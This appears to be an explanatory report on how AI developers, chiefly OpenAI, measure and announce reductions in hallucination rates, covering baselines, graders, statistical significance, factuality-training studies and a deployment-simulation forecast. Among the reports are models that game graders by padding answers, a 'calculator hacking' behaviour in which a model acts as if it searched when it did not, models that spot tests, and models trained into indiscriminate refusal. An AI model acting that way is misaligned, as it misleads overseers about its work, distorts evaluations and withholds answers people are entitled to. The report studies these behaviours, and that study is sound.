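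| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-4o | PersonQA | Off | Wrong answers | 37% lower |
| o3 (April 2025) | o1 | PersonQA | Off | Wrong answers | 106% higher |
| gpt-5-thinking (August 2025) | o3 | Production-like | On | Wrong claims | 65% lower |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT queries | On | Answers with an error | 30% lower |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | Earlier models | High-stakes | On | Hallucination rate | 26.8% lower |
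| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | Flagged | Unclear | Answers with an error | 3% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | Unclear | Wrong claims | 52.5% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Unclear | Answers with an error | 68% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | Unclear | Hallucination rate | 66% lower |

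The percentages for PersonQA and GPT-6 Astra are calculated from rates that OpenAI published. The table ends in September because the November announcement of GPT-6.2 has no factuality heading.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, reports a score 40% higher than GPT-3.5's, which is a gain in score, not a reduction in errors. It could mean a rise from 20% to 28%, which would remove a tenth of the errors, or from 70% to 98%, which would remove 93% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports a gain of 19 percentage points on avoiding false statements about the world. If both figures describe the same test, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so errors fell by about 36%. OpenAI built the system card's test from real outputs that had been flagged as false, which it reviewed before using.

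Compounding the reductions makes sense only if OpenAI compared each model with the one just before it, using the same prompts, grader and unit. The closest case is from 2026, when a free ChatGPT user would have moved from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant and then to GPT-5.6 Luna. On high-stakes prompts, the reductions for the three models were 26.8%, 52.5% and about 60%, which compound to 86%. On flagged conversations, eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* gives the first model's reduction as 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. With the later reductions of 37.3% and about 30%, the total is between 60% and 66%. About two and a half to three times as many of the original errors remain in the second calculation as in the first.

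Even this chain of comparisons may not hold, because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June. The model it used as a baseline in August may not be the one it tested for the May announcement, and OpenAI identifies the baseline for the factuality results only as "GPT-5.5 Instant". Such updates can make a large difference. On challenging prompts about gore, OpenAI found that the share of acceptable answers rose from 60% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 80% after the May update and 83% after the June one.

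### When the error rate went up

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test that asks for publicly available facts about people. Models take it without web access, according to OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a page of test results. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19% on the test, down from 30% for GPT-4o (*OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models*, 2025).

Two months later, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models had done worse than o1, an older one. Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, reproduced the results and noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have shared any further details of the test. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures. The other two follow from them if both rates are shares of all questions, as they are for SimpleQA:

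| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The headlines were about o3's hallucination rate, which was twice o1's. But o3 also answered many more questions and got more of them right. Among the questions each model answered, o3's error rate was about 41% higher than o1's, which is a smaller decline but still a real one. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones, so o1 was the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, with fewer correct answers and three times as many wrong ones.

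The hallucination section of the GPT-5 system card, published four months later, has no PersonQA results. It reports results on SimpleQA and the production-like prompts instead, and those prompts are surely a better guide to everyday use than a quiz about people. But the change also ended the series of PersonQA results just after the worst one, so readers can't tell how much of the decline GPT-5 reversed.

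### One model, two sets of scores

The fast turnover of tests would be less of a problem if a model kept roughly the same score from one system card to the next. OpenAI first published scores for gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card. In December 2025, it tested the model again for OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. Lyubimova, in *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, gives the new results:

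| Model | When OpenAI reported it | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Lyubimova's article is a short secondary report, but its 8.8% figure matches OpenAI's own announcement. Since August, gpt-5-thinking's share of wrong claims had fallen by three quarters, while its share of answers with a major error had risen by half.

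OpenAI describes the prompts and the grader in almost the same words in both cards. The December card doesn't explain the new scores beyond the usual note that results for older models come from their latest versions. An improved version of gpt-5-thinking could account for the drop in wrong claims, but that version should also have made fewer major errors.

Judging by these figures, the grader seems to have counted differently in December than in August. In August, an average answer from gpt-5-thinking contained about 7.5 claims, and if errors were independent, only about one error in seven was major. At that proportion, answers in December would need to average nearly 50 claims for a 1.1% error rate to leave 7.3% of them with a major error. If every error was major, about 7 claims would be enough. So the grader probably extracted many more claims from each answer, classified far more of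 the errors as major, or both.

The first explanation has some support. For the public LongFact and FActScore prompts, OpenAI told its grader to expect as many as 100 claims per answer. Gpt-5-thinking's error rate on those prompts was between 0.7% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The 1.1% from December would fit well with a similar grader, but this is only a guess, and a different mix of prompts could also have contributed.

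Directly comparing figures from the August and December system cards is misleading. o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong in August and GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% wrong in December, which looks like a 94% reduction. A better method is to link the two tests through gpt-5-thinking, which took both, as statisticians link two price indexes when the basket of goods changes. The error rate fell by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking on the first test and by 27% from gpt-5-thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking on the second, a combined reduction of about 74%. For answers with a major error, the direct comparison gives a 74% reduction and the linked one gives 83%, so the direct comparison understates the improvement.

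Linking results across tests assumes that each relative reduction would have been the same on the other test, which is doubtful because reductions vary so much between prompt sets. Rounding also matters when rates are this low. A reported fall from 1.1% to 0.8% could be a relative reduction of anywhere from 19% to 35% before rounding.

### Several gains from one release

The choice of baseline can also make a release look better. With search, GPT-5.1 Thinking made a major error in 8.8% of answers, up from 7.3% for the GPT-5 model it replaced. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of 5.8% was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's. Part of the reported gain therefore came from reversing an earlier increase in errors. Adding up announced improvements would overstate overall progress because it would leave out that increase.

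OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), the announcement published on the same day as the card, states that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its appendix adds results without search, which show a much smaller improvement. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025) gives the system card's rates without search. Together with Lyubimova's figures, they produce five different gains for the same pair of models:

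| Source of the figures | Search | Unit | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | On | Answers | 8.8% | 6.1% | 31% |
| Announcement | Off | Answers | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6% |
| System card | On | Answers | 8.8% | 5.8% | 34% |
| System card | Off | Answers | 12.7% | 10.9% | 14% |
| System card | On | Claims | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% |

*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* reports that an OpenAI product lead gave another figure, 38% fewer errors, at a press briefing. In the card's text, OpenAI describes the model as "on par with" its predecessors "(or slightly better)".

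The rates for GPT-5.1 Thinking are the same in the announcement and the card, which suggests that both report results from the same test and that the "errors" in the announcement are major ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking differ by 0.3 points with search and 1.1 points without. OpenAI may have tested two versions of the new model or given it different amounts of reasoning. The 1.1-point difference more than doubles the gain without search, though it would hardly matter if the error rate were 50%.

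The card also reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five areas, including law and finance, when the model can browse. That rate is presumably a share of claims. Across the full set of prompts, 5.8% of answers contained a major error, so a lawyer who read the rate as a share of answers would expect far fewer mistakes than the test found.

### How large a gain could be due to chance

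Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 answers each and finds errors in 10% of the old model's answers and 8% of the new one's. The new model's error rate is 20% lower in relative terms. To see whether chance could explain the gap, divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a random difference between two such samples:

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0128

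z = (0.10 − 0.08) ÷ 0.0128 ≈ 1.6

A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 12% of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the relative change runs from a 40% reduction to a 6% increase. The developer would need about 3,200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

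By the same calculation, GPT-5.2's fall from 8.8% to 6.1% with search is significant with about 725 answers from each model, but its fall from 12.7% to 12.0% without search would need about 17,000 from each. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of answers. Lyubimova writes of "thousands of prompts", which would be more than enough for the first result but probably not for the second.

Claim-level rates can make a test look much larger than it is. If 1,000 answers contain 20 claims each, the developer has 20,000 claims, but they aren't 20,000 independent pieces of evidence. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the publications wrong all at once. One unreliable web page can also cause several errors in an answer. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *r* is how strongly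 errors within an answer are correlated:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 20,000 claims provide about as much information as 6,900 independent ones. Suppose the old model gets 2% of its claims wrong and the new one 1.6%. Treating the claims as independent gives a z of 3.0, but adjusting for the correlation lowers it to about 1.8, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

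Developers can recover some of this lost precision by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for every model, and if both models answer the same ones, this shared difficulty cancels out. Take the first example again, with 1,000 prompts, 100 errors by the old model and 80 by the new one. Only the prompts on which exactly one model fails help to tell them apart:

| Prompts both models get wrong | Only the old model wrong | Only the new model wrong | z |
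|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92 | 72 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 2.6 |

Here z is the difference between the two middle columns divided by the square root of their sum. If the models' failures are unrelated, both will fail on about 8 of the same prompts, and comparing their results prompt by prompt adds no certainty. If they both fail on 60 of the same prompts, the same two error rates are good evidence of an improvement. Successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses, so OpenAI's gains may be more certain than the simple calculation suggests, but outsiders can't check this from the two error rates alone. Developers can analyze error rates for individual claims in a similar way, by calculating the difference between the models' rates on each prompt and treating the prompt as the unit of analysis.

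Pairing reduces random noise but not bias. If a flagged set favours the new model, pairing narrows the margin of error without removing that advantage.

In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI explains how it calculates confidence intervals for tests of dangerous capabilities and warns that its method can understate the uncertainty in small tests. For the August 2026 factuality results, OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol's gains statistically significant, but the text gives neither a confidence interval nor the number of prompts.

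### Comparing companies

Differences between companies are harder to judge because their internal tests rarely include each other's models. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz says OpenAI's announcements follow a "strict 'no one else exists' policy". Without a shared model, two companies' tests can't be linked the way gpt-5-thinking links OpenAI's own tests.

The published rates for GPT-4o show how misleading a direct comparison could be:

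| Test of GPT-4o | Rate |
|---|---|
| Unsupported content in summaries of public documents | 1.5% |
| Wrong claims on production-like prompts, with search | 12.9% |
| Answers with a major error on production-like prompts, with search | 20.6% |
| Wrong answers on PersonQA, without search | 30% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA, without search | 52% |

*OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* compares PersonQA with a summarization benchmark on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 30% on PersonQA and 1.5% on the summaries. If two different companies had reported these rates, most readers would conclude that the one reporting 1.5% had a far more reliable model. The gains also differ between the benchmarks. GPT-4.5's rate was 37% lower than GPT-4o's on PersonQA and 20% lower on the summaries.

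A public benchmark solves part of the problem, since one tester can run every company's model with the same prompts and grader, but the settings still have to match. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional in the July and September 2026 cards. The August card lists the version tuned for ChatGPT under the same name. OpenAI ran that version at the lowest reasoning settings in its safety tests, and it scored 54.0 on the benchmark, so a competitor could truthfully quote either score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

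### The case for and against self-reported results

A developer that tests its own model decides which results to publish, and it has a product to sell. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* describes a company under pressure from Google, and OpenAI tells professionals in the announcement to expect fewer mistakes in research and analysis. OpenAI put the 30% reduction in the main text and the results without search in an appendix. Its August 2026 announcement likewise featured only the prompts on which Luna improved most. Even if its statements are true and its tests are well run, a company that measures several prompt sets, with and without search, per claim and per answer, will usually have at least one impressive number to report.

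OpenAI's record also suggests that such figures are not only marketing. It published the PersonQA results that led to the bad headlines in 2025, and later reported that GPT-5.5 reduced the share of flagged conversations with an error by only 3%. In the GPT-5.2 announcement, it said that the models that detect errors "may make errors themselves" and that error rates are far higher per answer than per claim. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, thought that a factuality test based on ChatGPT queries "seems like a great idea", though he was surprised that the company didn't seem to check errors at several levels.

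Developers have good reasons to keep the prompts private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a conversation can identify someone even after the developer has removed the names. Publishing the prompts can also spoil the test, because questions and answers spread across the web and end up in training data. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a minority of the exam problems it used to test GPT-4 had been in the model's training data. A model with search can also look up published answers during the test. For one public biology test in the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI blocks a list of websites and has people review any attempts that look like cheating.

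Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold other details, such as the number of prompts, the share about medicine and the grader's instructions, because these would reveal little about any user. OpenAI published its grading instructions for public prompts in 2025 without exposing anyone's conversations.

Outside checks can also catch honest mistakes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. It recorded the correction in the card's change log. An outsider could also have found the discrepancy by running HealthBench, which is public, but only someone inside OpenAI could have noticed the same mistake in the results on the flagged conversations.

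OpenAI advises against directly comparing the safety scores in the Astra card with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The warning is about tests of harmful content, but the reasons apply equally to factuality, as the two sets of scores for gpt-5-thinking show.

Changing a test is often the right decision, because a developer that never did so would end up comparing models on questions they can all answer. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, at a little over a year old, is close to the point where noise hides any further progress, and it recommends HealthBench Professional instead. When a developer switches tests, it can run both the old and new models on both tests so that readers can see how much of an apparent gain comes from the new test.

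### What a checkable claim would disclose

Most of what a reader needs would fit on a page:

- The exact version of each model, with its reasoning effort, search settings and any instructions about length or guessing.
- How many prompts the developer used, how it chose them, and whether it selected any because one of the compared models had failed on them.
- What counts as a claim and as a major error, and how the grader treats claims it can't verify.
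- The error rates of both models, per claim and per answer, along with the average number of claims and the share of questions each model declined to answer.
- A confidence interval that treats each prompt as the unit, and the number of prompts on which only one of the models made an error.
- Which model did the grading, its instructions, and how often it wrongly accepted or rejected claims from each model when people checked them.
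- Results from every factuality test the developer ran for the release, including those that showed no gain.
- Scores on the previous test whenever the developer introduces a new one, and a dated record of corrections.

The GPT-5.2 announcement meets several of these conditions. It names the models, states that OpenAI used search and the maximum reasoning effort, and gives error rates with and without search. It leaves out the number of prompts and a margin of error, which OpenAI could add in one sentence.

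Disclosure alone wouldn't let anyone verify that the developer had followed its own description. An outside auditor could do so by working inside the company's systems, drawing a random sample of the private prompts, rerunning both models and having independent people check the models' claims. The prompts would never leave the company, which would protect users' privacy and keep the test secret. A sample of 1,000 prompts would be too small to confirm every 20% gain, but it would reveal a misconfigured test or a grader that heavily favours one model.

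## Does training against factual errors carry over to other kinds of question?

Developers rarely disclose how they train a model to make fewer factual errors, so outsiders can't tell how closely a private test set resembles the training data. Published training studies usually describe the training prompts, the scoring and the tests, so one can measure how far a gain carries over to other kinds of question. Most of these studies use open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, probably far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT. They can show what effects such training can have, but they are weaker evidence of its effects in any particular release.

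Most of these studies use reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt several times, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. They used GPT-4.1 to pick prompts that called for checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They saved up to ten web pages for each prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three. Qwen3 answered from memory, and a larger Qwen model compared each whole answer with passages from the saved pages. An answer scored 1 if the larger model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any, regardless of how many.

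The answer "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scores 1. To keep the model from giving mostly such answers, the researchers penalized it for drifting too far from the original Qwen3. When they weakened the penalty in a side experiment, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers.

They then ran four tests. WildHallucinations, which asks about subjects from real chatbot conversations, is the closest to the training prompts. The biography test repeats one fixed request with different names. PopQA's short questions and GPQA's multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science are the least similar. On those two, the researchers told the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure. These are the results for the larger model:

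| Test | What the error rate measures | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | Wrong claims | 47.6% | 29.2% | 39% |
| Biographies | Wrong claims | 76.2% | 45.8% | 40% |
| PopQA | Wrong answers | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62% |
| GPQA | Wrong answers | 50.0% | 28.3% | 43% |

The gain was at least as large on the unfamiliar formats. For the smaller model, it was 43% on the first three tests and 32% on GPQA. (The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, but those are percentage points.)

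On short questions, however, the gain depended on allowing the model to abstain. When the researchers told the larger model to guess, training lowered its error rate only from 79.8% to 79.4% on PopQA and from 51.8% to 51.2% on GPQA. Training had taught it almost no new facts, so a user who asked for its best guess would have seen hardly any improvement.

The model's other abilities held up well. Its scores fell from 54.7 to 53.9 on AlpacaEval and from 18.7 to 17.9 on ArenaHard, which both use a language model to grade open-ended answers. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, its score fell from 87.2 to 85.2. The average over ten such tests rose slightly. But the researchers stopped training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, so the results partly reflect that rule.

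Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding overall quality, as judged by a language model, and the share of wrong claims in biographies rose from 76% to 80%. Training that makes answers more appealing can evidently make them less accurate.

### Do other researchers get the same gains?

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports a similarly broad improvement for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Another Llama model wrote the training prompts, imitating examples from WildChat and LongFact. Across six tests of long answers, the average share of wrong claims fell from 55% to 32%. The relative reduction ranged from 29% on biographies to 51% on FactBench, a set of hard prompts from real conversations. It was 49% on LongFact, the test most like the training prompts, so again similarity to the training data doesn't explain the differences well. The study didn't test short questions.

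A rival group got very different results with the same methods. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran both kinds of training for comparison with their own method. The table shows the share of wrong claims before and after training:

| Model and reward | Test | Original study | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing reward | Biographies | 76.2% to 45.8% | 69.3% to 70.4% |
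| Llama 3.1 8B, reward for supported claims | Average of five shared tests | 58.0% to 34.2% | 37.1% to 37.0% |

The graders clearly differ. On FACTORY, one of the shared tests, the original study's grader marked 78% of the untrained Llama model's claims wrong, while the later study's grader marked 41% wrong. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the new method lowered Qwen3-8B's average error rate from 40% to 29% under the later grader. Different training settings may matter more, and researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method. In the rerun, the Llama model's answers contained more supported claims, which suggests that its reward gave more weight to detail than to accuracy. Until a neutral group repeats these experiments, the large gains in the original studies are best treated as achievable rather than typical.

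### Why a gain can stay narrow

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that accuracy gains carried over between biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, though training on the same subject usually worked better. Models can also make fewer errors by saying less, and the paper measures this effect separately. The researchers had models write biographies, removed claims that seemed false based on the model's internal activity, and trained the model on what was left. For one model, Mistral 7B, the share of correct claims rose from 30% to 77%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 63 to about 11. When the researchers removed claims at random instead, the share still rose to 53%, so about half of the gain came from training on shorter text rather than from choosing which claims to remove.

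A developer without such a control can at least count correct claims per answer. In the biographies written by Chen and colleagues' model, total claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but correct ones only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped errors. The result was less favourable in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where one version of the model lowered the share of wrong claims on LongFact from 10% to 4%, but correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 11.

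Brevity can also spread to requests that call for longer answers. In *InstructReplay* (2026), models trained on factual answers of about 30 tokens (word fragments) began to answer general requests briefly too. One replied to a request for a letter with a single sentence. This problem would show up in a test of ordinary writing requests but not in a count of claims.

A model can also learn to refuse indiscriminately. Wang and colleagues gave their model 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, so guessing raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 10%. On SimpleQA, the original model's guesses were right less than 4% of the time. After training, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, and correct ones from 2.7% to 0.7%. The trained models also refused when asked for long answers, declining about 30% of the biography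 requests.

Other attempts to teach models when to decline a question did not carry over at all. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on questions about facts that change over time, such as who someone was married to in a given year. Some of the questions were unanswerable. After training, the model gave more exact answers than GPT-4o on that test. On SQuAD, which asks about a supplied passage, the original model had declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, while the trained model declined only 11. The original was too cautious, since it had also declined 1,047 questions that did have an answer, but training left the model with almost no caution. Only about 12% of the training questions were unanswerable, and when the researchers raised that share to half, the model refused everything.

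By contrast, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten training updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem nearly tripled a Qwen3 model's abstention rate on graduate-level science questions, to 72.5%, with few unnecessary refusals. The studies used different training methods and models, and either could explain the different results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that identical maths training moved Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks. A developer can test whether a habit of refusing is limited to one format by asking for the same facts in several formats and recording how often the model declines answerable and unanswerable questions in each.

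Training can also teach a model to exploit the grader. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the reward that produced the highest share of supported claims, 74.5%, was based on accuracy and detail but not relevance. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37% of the time, because the trained model padded them with true but less relevant statements. Rewarding relevance instead of detail raised that figure to 54% but lowered accuracy by about six points. To catch such padding, the final test should also measure whether answers address the question.

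Finally, a model may memorize the facts it practised. If a developer trained a model on old complaints and then tested it on the same ones, errors could fall sharply there and nowhere else. Developers can check for this by comparing the gain on practised facts with the gain on new ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) removed facts that appeared in both the training and test sets, and still found better recall on almost all the other sets of questions. The consistent exception was SimpleQA, probably because the models knew too few of its answers. So memorizing can't explain all of the gains, although training didn't help much with the obscure facts that models most often get wrong.

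Models can also memorize falsehoods. A reasoning model may write several wrong guesses before it reaches the right answer, and rewarding the final answer reinforces the whole text, including those guesses. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, turned these guesses into options in multiple-choice questions. After training, models picked the false options 4.8 percentage points more often, compared with 0.2 points for falsehoods from questions left out of training. The increase was almost the same when the model had corrected itself in the same text. The effect is modest, and a model that picks a false option may not state it in conversation, but a test that checks only the answers practised in training would miss the effect.

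### Why a gain can spread

The most promising way to get a broad gain is to train a model to predict better whether its answers will be correct, because that skill is useful for a biography, a science question or a tax form. After training, Chen and colleagues' model declined 55% of the questions on PopQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. Accuracy would have stayed near 22% if the model had declined questions at random, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong, even though PopQA's format is unlike that of its training prompts.

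This doesn't prove that training improved the model's judgement, since the original model may have been equally uncertain but answered anyway. One way to check is to have both models state their confidence in each answer, then calculate how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A figure of 50% is no better than chance. The figure rises if training improves the model's judgement, but stays about the same if training only makes the model more cautious.

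*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a measure of this kind. The researchers trained a model only on maths and tested it on SimpleQA. It got very few answers right, but its confidence became a much better indicator of whether an answer was right, rivalling that of far more capable models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that judgement can carry over to a new subject even when knowledge doesn't.

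Not every model trained to abstain has learned to judge when it should. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested several such models that were given search results. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% before training, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Ordinary models could reach nearly the same rate of correct refusals while attempting far more questions. Other kinds of training can make abstention worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. A commercial release usually combines many kinds of training, so one kind could partly undo the gain in judgement from another.

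Gains from better use of search could carry over even more widely, since a model that looks things up and reads them carefully doesn't need to know the subject already. These training studies offer little evidence on this. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, only the grader saw the web pages, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* leaves search to future work.

Luo and colleagues also tested models that received evidence with the question, using a score that combines accuracy and completeness. For Qwen3-8B's biographies, the evidence alone raised the score from 40 to 84. Their full training method then added 4 points, compared with 10 without evidence. On FAVA, a more varied set of questions, the evidence alone added 2 points and training then added 8, twice as much as it did without evidence. A gain measured without search can therefore shrink or grow once a model has sources to read.

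A test that supplies the evidence measures only how well a model reads. To separate reading from searching, a developer could first give the old and new models the same pages and count the claims in their answers that contradict those pages. The developer could then let both models search freely and record how often each one searches and whether it finds the relevant page.

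## Can a developer forecast error rates in real use before release?

A developer with access to real conversations can test transfer more directly than an outside training study can, because it can predict how often a new model will go wrong in use, release the model, and then count how often it does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to do this called Deployment Simulation, in which the new model answers messages from old ChatGPT conversations. Two of the 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked are close to simple factual error, though none is exactly that. The study also compares a set of hard private prompts with real use, a comparison developers rarely publish.

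### How the simulation works

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will show each of 20 behaviours by having it reply to messages from recent conversations with an older model. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip to Lisbon and then asked whether a museum was open on Mondays. If OpenAI randomly picks the museum question, it keeps the conversation up to and including that question, deletes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it, and has the new model reply instead. GPT-5 Thinking then labels any of the 20 behaviours it finds in the new reply. If 30 of 100,000 replies get a particular label, the forecast for that behaviour is 30 per 100,000. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking grades the new model's real replies using the same instructions, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

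*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, software built on the API, and conversations with attached files.

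For the three older models, the researchers made the predictions in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published GPT-5.4 results use these later forecasts, which the researchers made without knowing the real rates but not entirely before release.

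Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognize, which matters if models behave better when they think they are being tested. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional benchmarks. This advantage may not last. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs in 9.6% of cases that the model suspected a test. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

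### How close the forecasts came

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be either about 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were far larger. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the GPT-5.4 forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2.

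Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses these prompts in its system cards and launch decisions. Like the flagged set of factual errors, they consist of past failures. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

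The 13 cases all involve disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, because the challenging prompts cover nothing else. Across all behaviours that changed this much, including dishonest ones, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The key points of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the 92% as the share of "error trends" predicted correctly, so readers could easily think it includes factual errors.

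Three of the six misses behind the challenging prompts' 54% were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction. Without those ties, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method was much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9.

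Even when hard prompts show the right direction, they can be a poor guide to the size of a change. These examples are calculated from the paper's rates:

| Behaviour and models | Change on challenging prompts | Change in simulation | Change in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 87% lower | 27% lower | 53% lower |
| Hateful content, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 171% higher | 76% higher | 119% higher |
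| Help with nonviolent crime, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 100% lower | 39% lower | 14% lower |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 41% lower | 33% lower | 67% higher |

Some of the mismatch is due to chance, since these behaviours are rare. But a developer that reported only the first column would have announced an 87% reduction in hateful content when the real reduction was 53%, and an improvement on sexual content when the problem was getting worse. The simulation also failed to predict the increase in sexual content. The remaining rates differ even more, with GPT-5.1 producing hateful content in 15.9% of its answers to the challenging prompts and 0.038% of real replies, a roughly 400-fold difference.

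This is the closest published parallel for whether a gain on a flagged set carries over, and it gives reason for caution about the size of such gains. The parallel is limited, though, because models seldom produce hateful content, and usually only when someone steers them towards it, while factual errors turn up in answers to ordinary questions. A set of hard factual prompts might therefore represent everyday errors better than a set of hard prompts about hate represents everyday hateful output.

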